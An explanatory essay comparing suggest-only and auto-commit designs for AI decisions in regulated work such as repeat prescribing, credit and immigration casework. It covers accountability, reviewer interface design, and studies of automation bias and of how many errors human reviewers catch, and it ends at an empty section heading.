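# Human review and automatic commitment of AI decisions in regulated workflows

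## What it means for an AI system to commit a decision

To *commit* a decision is to put it into effect, so that it changes a record, a right, a payment or a treatment. Examples include sending a prescription to the pharmacy, rejecting a loan application, making an insurance payment or stopping a public benefit. In a *suggest-only* design, the AI system passes each decision to a person, and nothing changes until that person approves it. In an *auto-commit* design, the AI's decision takes effect without a person approving that case first.

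In much office work an organisation can pick either design as it likes. It has less freedom in a regulated workflow, meaning one in which law or a licence fixes who may decide, on what grounds and with what record. Take controlled drugs in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 1306*, only an individual practitioner may issue a prescription for one, and that practitioner needs authority to prescribe from the state as well as a federal registration (or an exemption from it). The U.S. Code's *Prescriptions* section adds a duty to keep the prescriptions for the drugs in its Schedule II. For grounds, a British example is clearer. The GMC's *Good practice in prescribing and managing medicines and devices* (2022) allows doctors to prescribe only when they have adequate knowledge of the patient's health and are satisfied that the medicine serves the patient's need. (The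 GMC, or General Medical Council, licenses doctors in the United Kingdom.)

Credit, insurance and public benefits have their own rules for decisions. Regulation B, the American rule on equal credit opportunity, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status. A lender that refuses a consumer must also notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, give specific reasons (at least if she asks) and keep the file for 25 months. Many American states license the adjusters who settle insurance claims, and require insurers to explain a denial by the terms of the policy. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before a state ends someone's welfare payments, it must offer her a hearing with an impartial official who decides on the evidence and gives reasons.

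### One request in five steps

A hypothetical clinic service handles 1,000 repeat-prescription requests a month, each to renew a medicine the patient already takes. The service's AI proposes the wrong outcome for 2% of requests, or 20 a month. Some of these proposals would issue a medicine the patient should not have, and others would withhold one the patient needs. Both figures are invented, but the workload is modest. According to NHS England's *Electronic repeat dispensing*, English practices generate up to 410 million repeat prescriptions a year, on average more than 375 a week for each general practitioner (family doctor), which is well above 1,000 a month.

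A patient of the invented service asks for another 28 days of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug. At intake, the service receives the request, matches it to the patient and the correct entry on her list of repeat medicines, and opens her record. In English practices this is clerical work. NHS Dorset's *The Wessex edited, summary version of the Royal College of General Practitioners* (2025), a toolkit practices use to assess their own repeat prescribing, describes a process in which administrative staff handle a request from its arrival until it reaches clinical authorisation.

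The next step is analysis, in which the AI compares the request with the record. The toolkit's questions indicate what it might check, such as whether the request falls before the patient's medication review date or within the number of issues the prescriber authorised, whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires, and whether she is ordering too early or has gone months without the medicine. The AI then uses the results to form a proposal, which in this service can be to issue the drug, refuse it, or refer the request to a clinician. It proposes to issue the ramipril.

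A person or an automated system then commits the decision by signing and sending the prescription. In England it goes to the NHS Spine, the national system from which the patient's pharmacy downloads it. Until it is sent, anyone at the clinic can delete the proposal without affecting the patient, but afterwards the pharmacy has the authority to supply the drug.

The last step is to record who made the request, the results of the checks, who or what decided, and when. NHS England describes an audit trail for electronic repeat dispensing, in which the prescriber authorises many issues of a prescription at once. The trail runs from prescribing to dispensing and includes the reason for any cancellation.

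Suppose a hospital doctor stopped the ramipril last week and nobody has entered her letter in the clinic's record. (This lapse is foreseeable; NHS Dorset asks practices whether they have a clear process for taking stopped medicines off the repeat list.) Intake misses the letter, analysis finds no problem, and the AI proposes to issue the drug. This is one of the month's 20 errors. In a suggest-only service, the proposal waits in a queue until a prescriber reviews it. The prescriber may read the letter and refuse the request, or may also miss it and sign. In an auto-commit service, the proposal becomes a prescription within seconds. A pharmacist could still query it, since pharmacies also check that medicines remain safe and appropriate, but the clinic will already have issued it.

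### Adviser or decider

The two versions of the service run the same model on the same inputs, and it makes the same 20 wrong proposals in both. They differ only in who or what performs the fourth step. Changing that may only take a different setting in the software around the model, so nobody can tell from a model's accuracy whether it advises or decides. But the setting does affect how many errors reach patients. With auto-commit, all 20 take effect. With suggest-only, the number depends on the reviewer: none if she corrects every wrong proposal, 20 if she corrects none, and possibly more than 20 if she also changes some of the 980 correct proposals to wrong ones.

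A rough way to tell the designs apart is to ask what would happen if no staff were working. In a suggest-only service, requests would pile up and no patient would get a prescription, whereas an auto-commit service would keep issuing them. The test is useful for intermediate designs, some of which look more like human review than they are. If a proposal takes effect after 24 hours unless a clinician objects, the system commits automatically, and the clinician has a *review window* in which to stop it. Other services use *routing*, which means they commit some cases automatically and send the rest to a person.

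Prescribing in England already uses computers at the commit step, without AI. In electronic repeat dispensing, the prescriber signs once for up to 13 issues at 28-day intervals, 364 days in all, and the Spine releases each issue on schedule. The prescriber settled every issue when she signed, so the software has nothing left to choose. A better example of automatic commitment is what happens after a patient dies. When the national register of patients receives notice of the death, the Spine cancels the outstanding prescriptions without anyone approving the cancellation. This is hard to object to because the software follows a simple, fixed rule and the death is seldom in doubt. An AI system at the same step, by contrast, selects the outcome with a model that has an error rate.

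The distinction is partly formal, because a person can commit a decision without thinking about it. MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, accepts in *Prescribing pitfalls* that it is "a fact of life" that GPs often check repeats less closely than one-off prescriptions. The Royal College of General Practitioners and the Royal Pharmaceutical Society have asked for a national review of "bulk authorisation" of repeats, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. A prescriber who approves 80 requests in one go has probably not considered each one. A signature is therefore weak evidence that anybody looked, and a suggest-only service cannot rely on its reviewers to remove the 20 errors. But the signature still identifies a person who could have refused and is accountable for not doing so.

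The same distinction applies to people who work in medicine. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* treats proposing a prescription-only medicine as a separate activity from reviewing and signing the prescription. Physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who work alongside doctors but are not doctors, may propose a medicine but have no power to review and sign the prescription. This holds even for an associate who earlier qualified to prescribe as a nurse because, as the GMC explains, prescribing rights belong to the profession in which a person gained them and do not carry over to the new role. She knows as much about ramipril as she did before, but she lacks the authority to commit the decision, even if she is right about the drug. Similarly, if a clinic wants its AI to commit decisions rather than only propose them, a fall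 in the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would be a good reason to want the change but would not make it lawful.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had terms for this long before AI systems handled prescriptions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with remotely operated arms and sensors, and ranked the ways to divide work between human and computer on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At level 10 the computer does it and informs the human only if its program calls for that. The border between suggest-only and auto-commit falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, whereas at level 6 it carries out the action unless the human stops it in time.

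A single scale gives a whole job one rating, which hides differences between its parts. For example, a clinic whose software does all the intake and analysis while a doctor signs every prescription is highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. It rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions correspond to the first four steps of the prescription request.

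| Step | The ramipril request | Function in Parasuraman and colleagues | Who performs it: suggest-only | Who performs it: auto-commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Match the request to the patient and her record | Information acquisition | Software | Software |
| Analysis | Check review date, blood tests and ordering pattern | Information analysis | Software | Software |
| Proposal | Choose to issue, refuse or refer | Decision and action selection | Software, subject to a person's change | Software |
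| Commitment | Sign the prescription and send it | Action implementation | Person | Software |
| Record | Log the checks, the decision and its maker | None | Software | Software |

The engineering model of how people and machines share work fits regulated workflows imperfectly in two ways. It has no separate function for record-keeping, which the law makes a distinct duty in these workflows. It also treats selecting an option as the decision and implementing it as execution, whereas in a clinic the prescriber who signs makes the decision for legal purposes, even if the associate or the AI selected the option. Much confusion about whether "the AI decides" comes from using the word in both senses.

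Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed that a design be judged first by how the automation affects human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the severity of its consequences. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work. Before the AI arrived, the clinic's prescriber read the record and formed a view. Under suggest-only, she reads the AI's view and looks for errors in it, which is a different task and one she may be worse at.

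### Three meanings of accountability

People who ask for an "accountable" decision may want someone to give reasons for it, someone with the power to correct it, or someone who bears the legal consequences if it was wrong. In a small practice one doctor often fills all three roles, so the differences go unnoticed until something separates them.

The power to correct a decision can end before responsibility for it does. According to NHS England, a prescriber in England can cancel an electronic repeat dispensing item at any time, but if the pharmacy has already downloaded that issue, it must return it to the Spine before the cancellation works. Once the patient has taken the tablets, cancelling has no effect, but the duty to explain and the exposure to a claim remain. Responsibility can also pass to someone who did not make the decision. The original prescriber stays responsible for as long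 as the repeatable prescription runs, unless she leaves the practice, in which case the lead GP takes over. He is then responsible for prescriptions he did not write. He can cancel them, but he depends on what she put in the record to know the reasons behind them.

An AI system can log its inputs, generate an explanation (though this may not match what actually produced the output) and carry out a cancellation, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. A supplier that calls its AI "accountable" can therefore mean that the system gives reasons and can carry out corrections, but a person or an organisation has to bear the consequences.

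In Britain, when an AI system only suggests a prescription and a doctor signs it, the doctor is fairly clearly responsible for it. *Prescribing*, advice from the MDU, which defends doctors against claims, holds doctors responsible for every prescription they sign, even if non-clinical staff produced it. It would be hard to read this as excusing a doctor because software produced the prescription instead. But using an AI system in place of an associate removes an easily overlooked safeguard. The GMC requires its registrants to make sure that any repeat prescription they "propose or sign" is safe and appropriate. If an associate proposes a prescription and a doctor signs it, two professionals answer for it, each with a registration at stake, whereas only the doctor answers for one that an AI system proposes.

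Under auto-commit, no doctor has looked at the ramipril request. Someone must still answer for it, and that could be the clinician who approved the use of the system, the clinic that runs it, or the company that supplied it. None of them made a decision about this patient, though each may have made one covering a thousand requests a month, knowing that about 20 would go wrong.

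## How suggest-only designs keep the decision with a person

In a suggest-only service, a clinician is always on record as having made the decision about each patient. Whether she actually made it depends on what the AI's account has permission to do, what she sees when she reviews a suggestion, which buttons she has, and what records the system keeps.

### From draft to signature

The AI first saves its proposal as a draft. For the ramipril request, this is an unsigned prescription in a queue. The AI's account on the clinic's system can create drafts but not sign or send them. The software that sends prescriptions must enforce this restriction by refusing any prescription without a clinician's signature. If the AI is blocked only because it has no "send" command, a later update could add one without anyone meaning to change who decides.

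The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, separates recommendations from actions more fully in a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, and for what action. The ministry described it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. A clinic could copy this by having prescribers retype each prescription, but that would take time and add typing errors. A draft that becomes final when the prescriber signs it seems a reasonable compromise.

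The signature should cover only the version the reviewer saw. Suppose a prescriber opens the ramipril draft at 10:00, and at 10:02 a new blood result comes in and the AI changes its proposal. If she signs at 10:03, the system should refuse the signature and display the new draft, so that she doesn't approve something she hasn't read.

She needs to see the evidence for the proposal alongside it: the dose, the latest blood pressure and kidney tests with their dates, the medication review date, and a link from each to the original entry. She also needs to know what is missing. Because the ramipril patient's record lacks the hospital letter, "no problems found" would be true of everything the AI searched but would still mislead her. A better screen would list the sources the AI searched (the repeat list, test results, consultation notes) and those it did not (letters awaiting filing), so she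 would know where else to look.

She can now do one of four things:

- **Accept.** The prescription goes out as drafted.
- **Edit.** She might cut the supply from 28 days to 7 because a blood test is overdue. The system should then rerun its checks, since a clinician's slip in the dose box can do as much harm as a model's error.
- **Reject.** This stops the prescription, but the patient still needs an answer, so the system should create a refusal with reasons or a task to phone her. Clearing the item from the queue is not enough.
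- **Escalate.** She passes the request to someone with more knowledge or authority, such as the GP who manages the patient's heart condition. Without this option, an unsure reviewer has to approve or refuse, and approving is usually quicker.

Finally, the system records the AI's original proposal, the model version, the evidence shown on the screen, any change the reviewer made, her reasons, her signature and the time of each event. Saving only the final prescription would lose useful information. Suppose five wrong prescriptions went out last month. The AI may have made 20 errors, of which the prescriber corrected 15, or it may have made five, of which she corrected none. The clinic cannot tell which happened from the final versions alone. Comparing them with the AI's proposals shows what she changed, but somebody has to check the patient's record to learn whether she was right to change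 it.

### Where the service saves time

Everything before the signature can still run automatically, including filling in the form and ordering the queue. Suppose a prescriber needs three minutes to handle a request from scratch and one minute to review a prepared draft (these figures are invented too). The month's 1,000 requests then take her about 17 hours rather than 50. Auto-commit could save at most the remaining 17 hours, so the clinic gets two thirds of the possible saving while a person still makes each decision.

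The Home Office expects savings of this kind in asylum cases, where a caseworker still decides each claim. According to a press release quoted by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, in *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*, AI will summarise interview transcripts and find the relevant country advice, saving up to an hour a case. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, reports the ministry's figures as 23 minutes saved per case for interview summaries and 37 for policy search. These are the ministry's own claims, but even half the saving would be attractive with over 62,000 applications awaiting a first decision at the end of September 2025.

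Much of the time saved is time the caseworker would have spent reading and searching. The Home Office describes the tools as aids, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that they shape the information she uses to decide. The policy search tool draws almost exclusively on Home Office documents, and the group describes its output as summaries of summaries. The group also says that the ministry is slow to update its country guidance, and that narrow sources may disadvantage people in unusual circumstances.

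I find it hard to see a full answer to this. A caseworker who checks the summary against the whole transcript loses most of her 23 minutes, while one who trusts the summary may never learn of an arrest it left out. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source passage would help her check what the summary contains, but not what it omits.

### How the screen affects the choice

A prescriber who sees "issue" at the top of the screen reads the record with that answer in mind. This can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence should outweigh it. The service could instead hide the proposal until she has entered her own answer. The AI could not influence that answer, and any disagreement would give her a reason to look again. She might still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one, so the system should store both her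 first and final answers. She would also have to work out every case herself, which would use up part of the time saved. A clinic might hide the proposal for a random tenth of requests, which would take less of her time and show how often she reaches the AI's answer unaided.

If the AI presents only one option, "issue", the prescriber can approve it without considering anything else. If it sets out the case for issuing, refusing and referring, she at least has to choose. But whichever option comes first may act as a default, and the best course may not be listed, such as a lower dose or a phone call to ask whether the patient still takes the tablets. A free-text box for other outcomes is a simple precaution.

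Approving requests in batches saves time when nearly all the proposals are correct, as they are here, but a batch of 80 will contain between one and two errors on average. The prescriber has to find and open an incorrect proposal to reject it, but can approve all 80 with no further work.

IPIC has a similar imbalance even when staff take cases one at a time. Officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, as Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported after the group spent a year requesting documents about the tool. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International fears that staff with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations because approving is less work.

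The Home Office's account is more reassuring. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Both accounts could be accurate, since a caseworker without an acceptance quota may still have a pile of cases to clear. The ICO accepted the ministry's description, but it was ruling on whether the ministry could withhold documents, and had no need to test how carefully anyone reviewed a case. Privacy International, for its part, infers the pressure from the design and gives no rejection rate. So the imbalance is real, but its effect is unknown. (The Home Office also says IPIC is "not trained", so it may not count as AI. The problem of effort would be the same if it were.)

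It is reasonable to ask prescribers to explain rejections, because the explanations help the people who maintain the tool find its faults. If each takes two minutes to write, explaining the rejection of all 20 wrong proposals takes only 40 minutes a month across the clinic. But the prescriber decides one case at a time, and writing an explanation raises the time she spends on a doubtful request from one minute to three. Asking for reasons for acceptances too would make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal. But at 15 seconds each, reasons for 980 acceptances would take about four hours, and most would probably read "appropriate". I'd prefer a short menu of reasons for rejecting and an equally short question on a random sample of acceptances, such as which test result she relied on.

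### What never reaches the reviewer

A reviewer can correct only what she sees. Suppose the AI in a suggest-only service ranks requests by urgency and places a patient with two tablets left at number 900. That ranking is an automatic decision, and the patient may run out before anyone opens her request, even though no clinician has refused it.

The Home Office defends IPIC by saying that it recommends only which case to prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention bail conditions, returns and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme (the route by which EU citizens kept residence rights after Brexit). The ICO sided with the ministry on this point. But the ministry also argued that it must keep the rules secret, because people who knew them could make their cases "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement.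 If so, ranking a case low can amount to a decision to take no action, and ranking it high exposes the person to enforcement sooner. A caseworker can reject a case that IPIC recommends, but she has no button for one that it failed to recommend.

The same gap exists in live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In a privacy assessment quoted in Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*, the Home Office promises that a person will immediately review every alert and that identity will be checked a second time before officers act. The assessment also requires the data of anyone who triggers no alert to be deleted immediately. Officers can therefore catch false matches but not missed ones. This gap is deliberate and probably worth having, because closing it would mean keeping facial data on people nobody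 was looking for.

A clinic has less excuse, because it already holds the requests. It can set a maximum wait regardless of how the AI ranks a request, and have someone review a few requests picked at random from the bottom of the queue each day. It should also count requests at intake and again at decision, so that those the software failed to match to a patient are not lost.

### What the person is there to do

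All of this assumes that the reviewer's job is to catch errors, but organisations also want her there for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill in an automated decision process. The table applies them to the clinic.

| Role | Purpose | At the clinic, the prescriber... |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for individual circumstances, counter bias | Reads the letter and refuses the ramipril |
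| Resilience | Take over from a failing system, or stop it | Handles requests by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Make the decision more legitimate by giving reasons | Explains the refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Treats the patient as more than an entry in a queue |
| Accountability | Give liability or censure somewhere to fall | Answers to the GMC and the courts |
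| Stand-in | Act as proof that something happened, or represent human values | Signs, so that an inspector can see a review took place |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limits how many prescriptions can go out in an hour |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Remains employed |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Takes the patient's phone call |

One person often fills several of these roles, and some have nothing to do with accuracy. A prescriber who signs everything without reading it corrects no errors, but can still be held liable, provide proof of review and keep a job. Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers for rarely specifying which role they want the person to fill, which leaves nobody able to judge whether adding the person worked. They also warn of a "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which lawmakers add a human to make up for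 an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of the two simply added together.

Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates both the appeal of human review and its limits. Without human involvement, the agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. This doesn't prove that review halved the errors, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. After a class action, the state promised human involvement in every fraud finding, even though nearly half of the findings humans had previously reviewed were wrong.

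### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest an automated system tends to take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

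The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain fits this pattern. Its new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain used it in manual mode. As Crootof and colleagues recount, he did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong one. Ten sailors died, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

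In medicine, the concern is legal liability as well as blame. Lawton et al. (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the usual design reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI but leaves her legally answerable for the result. They call her a *liability sink* because she absorbs liability for a recommendation she could neither properly understand nor control. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) also expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. They want reformers to consider pooling the risk so that the cost does not fall on one person.

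Doctors may face a negligence claim for rejecting an AI's sound advice as well as for following its bad advice, according to Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that the organisation has called for a change in the law. It has an obvious interest in such a change, and a doctor who wrongly rejects a colleague's advice already runs a similar risk. But she can ask a colleague to explain his reasoning, and she usually cannot get an equally reliable explanation from a model. These claims about liability are also predictions of how courts will rule. An employer or an indemnifier may pay the damages, though the doctor would still have to answer to her regulator.

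I think these arguments succeed against a common version of suggest-only, in which the organisation adds a signature and changes nothing else, but they don't show that the signature is worthless. A named prescriber can give reasons in terms the patient can dispute. She can also use discretion, for example by issuing two months' supply to someone who is about to travel, even if the rule allows 28 days. And the patient can appeal to a person who can change the outcome, which an error log doesn't offer. All of this is possible even if the prescriber is no more accurate than the AI, but only if the clinic gives her a real choice.

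Time is the obvious requirement. If reviewing the month's requests properly takes 17 hours and the clinic rosters five, each request gets 18 seconds, and the clinic has in effect decided that she will sign most of them unread. She also needs access to the original records and some training in how the AI tends to fail. Her manager should not treat a high rejection rate as slow work. (Regulators look for much the same things when they judge whether human review is real.)

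A reviewer also needs the power to correct the underlying record, which organisations more easily forget. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a border watchlist system whose users could not amend wrong entries. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* found that the ministry had set up no dedicated way to report inaccuracies and had told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made correction virtually impossible. In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to a team that could no longer fix the records. A temporary reporting system followed a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the ministry had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The ICO does not describe Helios as AI, but the same problem can arise with AI suggestions. If the prescriber refuses the ramipril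 but cannot take it off the repeat list, the AI will probably propose it again next month, and she will have to catch the error again.

The remaining issue is liability. The clinic can agree with the supplier in advance who pays for harm from a software defect, and can confirm in writing that its indemnity covers a prescriber who departs from the AI's advice in good faith. But as the registered doctor, the prescriber remains professionally accountable whatever the contract says, so she also needs the right to stop using the tool when she no longer trusts it.

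## How many errors human reviewers catch

Even a prescriber with enough time, the full record and the right to refuse will miss some of the AI's errors. She will also change some proposals that were correct. Two rates describe how well she reviews. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong AI proposals that she corrects. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of correct proposals that she changes to wrong ones. If the AI's own error rate is e, then a share e(1 − d) of all cases stays wrong because she missed the error, and a share (1 − e)f becomes wrong because she intervened. The error rate after review is the sum of the two:

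e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In the clinic, e is 2%, so 20 of the month's 1,000 proposals are wrong and 980 are correct. Suppose the prescriber corrects half of the wrong proposals (d = 50%) and makes 1% of the correct ones wrong (f = 1%). On average, she then corrects 10 errors and introduces 9.8, which leaves 19.8 wrong decisions, or 1.98%. Her review takes about 17 hours a month and prevents about one error every five months.

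These values of d and f are invented, and small changes in them can greatly affect the result. Review reduces errors only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f. At an error rate of 2%, there are 49 correct proposals for every wrong one, so d must be more than 49 times f.

| AI's error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | False override rate (f) | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
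|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 20 | 19.8 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 20 | 11.0 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 20 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 59.0 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1% | 2 | 11.0 |

Cutting false overrides to one in a thousand helps slightly more here than raising detection to 90%. The last row is the awkward one. If the AI improves tenfold and the prescriber carries on as before, her review multiplies the errors by more than five. (In practice she might override less often as she came to trust the AI, but then she would probably catch fewer errors too.)

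A count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. The review is well worth 17 hours if the ten errors the prescriber catches would each have led to issuing a drug that a hospital had stopped, and the ten she introduces each delay a skin cream by a day. An average d also does not apply to every kind of error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, argues that a second reader adds safety only if she does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The missing ramipril letter is such a case, because even the most careful reading will not reveal it if it is absent from everything the prescriber can open.

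### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

To estimate d, researchers usually plant errors and count how many the reviewers correct. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists falsely believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

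| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column estimates d, and subtracting the middle column from 100% gives f. Even the very experienced readers miscategorized nearly 18% of the images that came with a correct suggestion. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main set, the formula gives these readers a final error rate of about 29%, barely better than the suggestions alone. The rate for inexperienced readers is about 38%, which is worse than the suggestions alone.

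A clinic should not assume that these rates apply to its prescribers. A radiologist using BI-RADS chooses among several neighbouring categories and can narrowly miss the correct one, whereas a prescriber mostly chooses between issuing and refusing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The study also compared images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, so it cannot show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

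*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With 30 readings in each group, these figures are rough, but experience seems to have protected readers more fully here than in the mammography experiment.

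An AI's misses may mislead human reviewers more than its false alarms do. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. But among healthy patients the tool had wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine a flagged spot and dismiss it, but when the tool misses a cancer, they have no particular spot to check.

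If that holds for prescriptions, the prescriber will catch the AI's wrongful refusals more often than its wrongful approvals. A refusal comes with a stated problem she can look up, such as an overdue blood test. The ramipril proposal comes with "no problems found", which gives her nothing specific to look up.

### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

Most of the radiology tools mark an image or suggest a category. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for its answer, which might persuade reviewers more than a coloured outline would.

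*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

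Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the faulty cases was closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were measuring the doctors. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the doctors might not be any better at spotting the ones that remained.

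Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that it was useless. Sánchez points out that an untrained group might have done even worse. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. So part of the problem is how people take advice from anyone, and replacing the AI with a colleague would not remove it.

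*AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

### Whether review improves on the AI alone

A doctor can do better with AI advice than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone matters more for a clinic choosing between suggest-only and auto-commit.

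In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language-model system they built to answer dermatology questions and cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

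The published counts also give d and f. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The doctors finished with the correct answer in 31 of those 92 (d = 34%) and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (f = 10%). Their final error rate was therefore 17.4%, higher than the 12.5% they would have had by accepting every answer from CORA. In 61 of the 67 false overrides, the doctor began with a wrong answer and kept it despite seeing CORA's correct one, and such errors were more common in this study than errors from deferring to CORA.

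Doctors who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that a citation supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that attract misleading citations may be harder. The clinic could still face a similar problem, because its screen links each claim in a proposal to the patient's record. A link to a genuine but outdated blood-pressure reading could make a bad proposal more convincing.

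*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combinations also tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI. A likely reason is that a person who is less accurate than the AI is also bad at judging which of its answers to reject.

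The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested systems much weaker than today's. Later trials with language models have not reversed the result. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* reports that two further trials, published in 2025 and 2026, found improvements when doctors used AI, but neither showed that the doctor and the AI together reliably beat the AI alone. The models in these trials are also out of date. When a model is more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake.

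All of these studies used written cases or test questions, in which the doctor and the AI work from nearly the same information. In a clinic, a prescriber may know something that is not in the record, such as a patient's remark last week that the tablets made her dizzy. That is the best reason to expect prescribers to do better in a clinic than the doctors in these studies did.

### When reviewers did catch the errors

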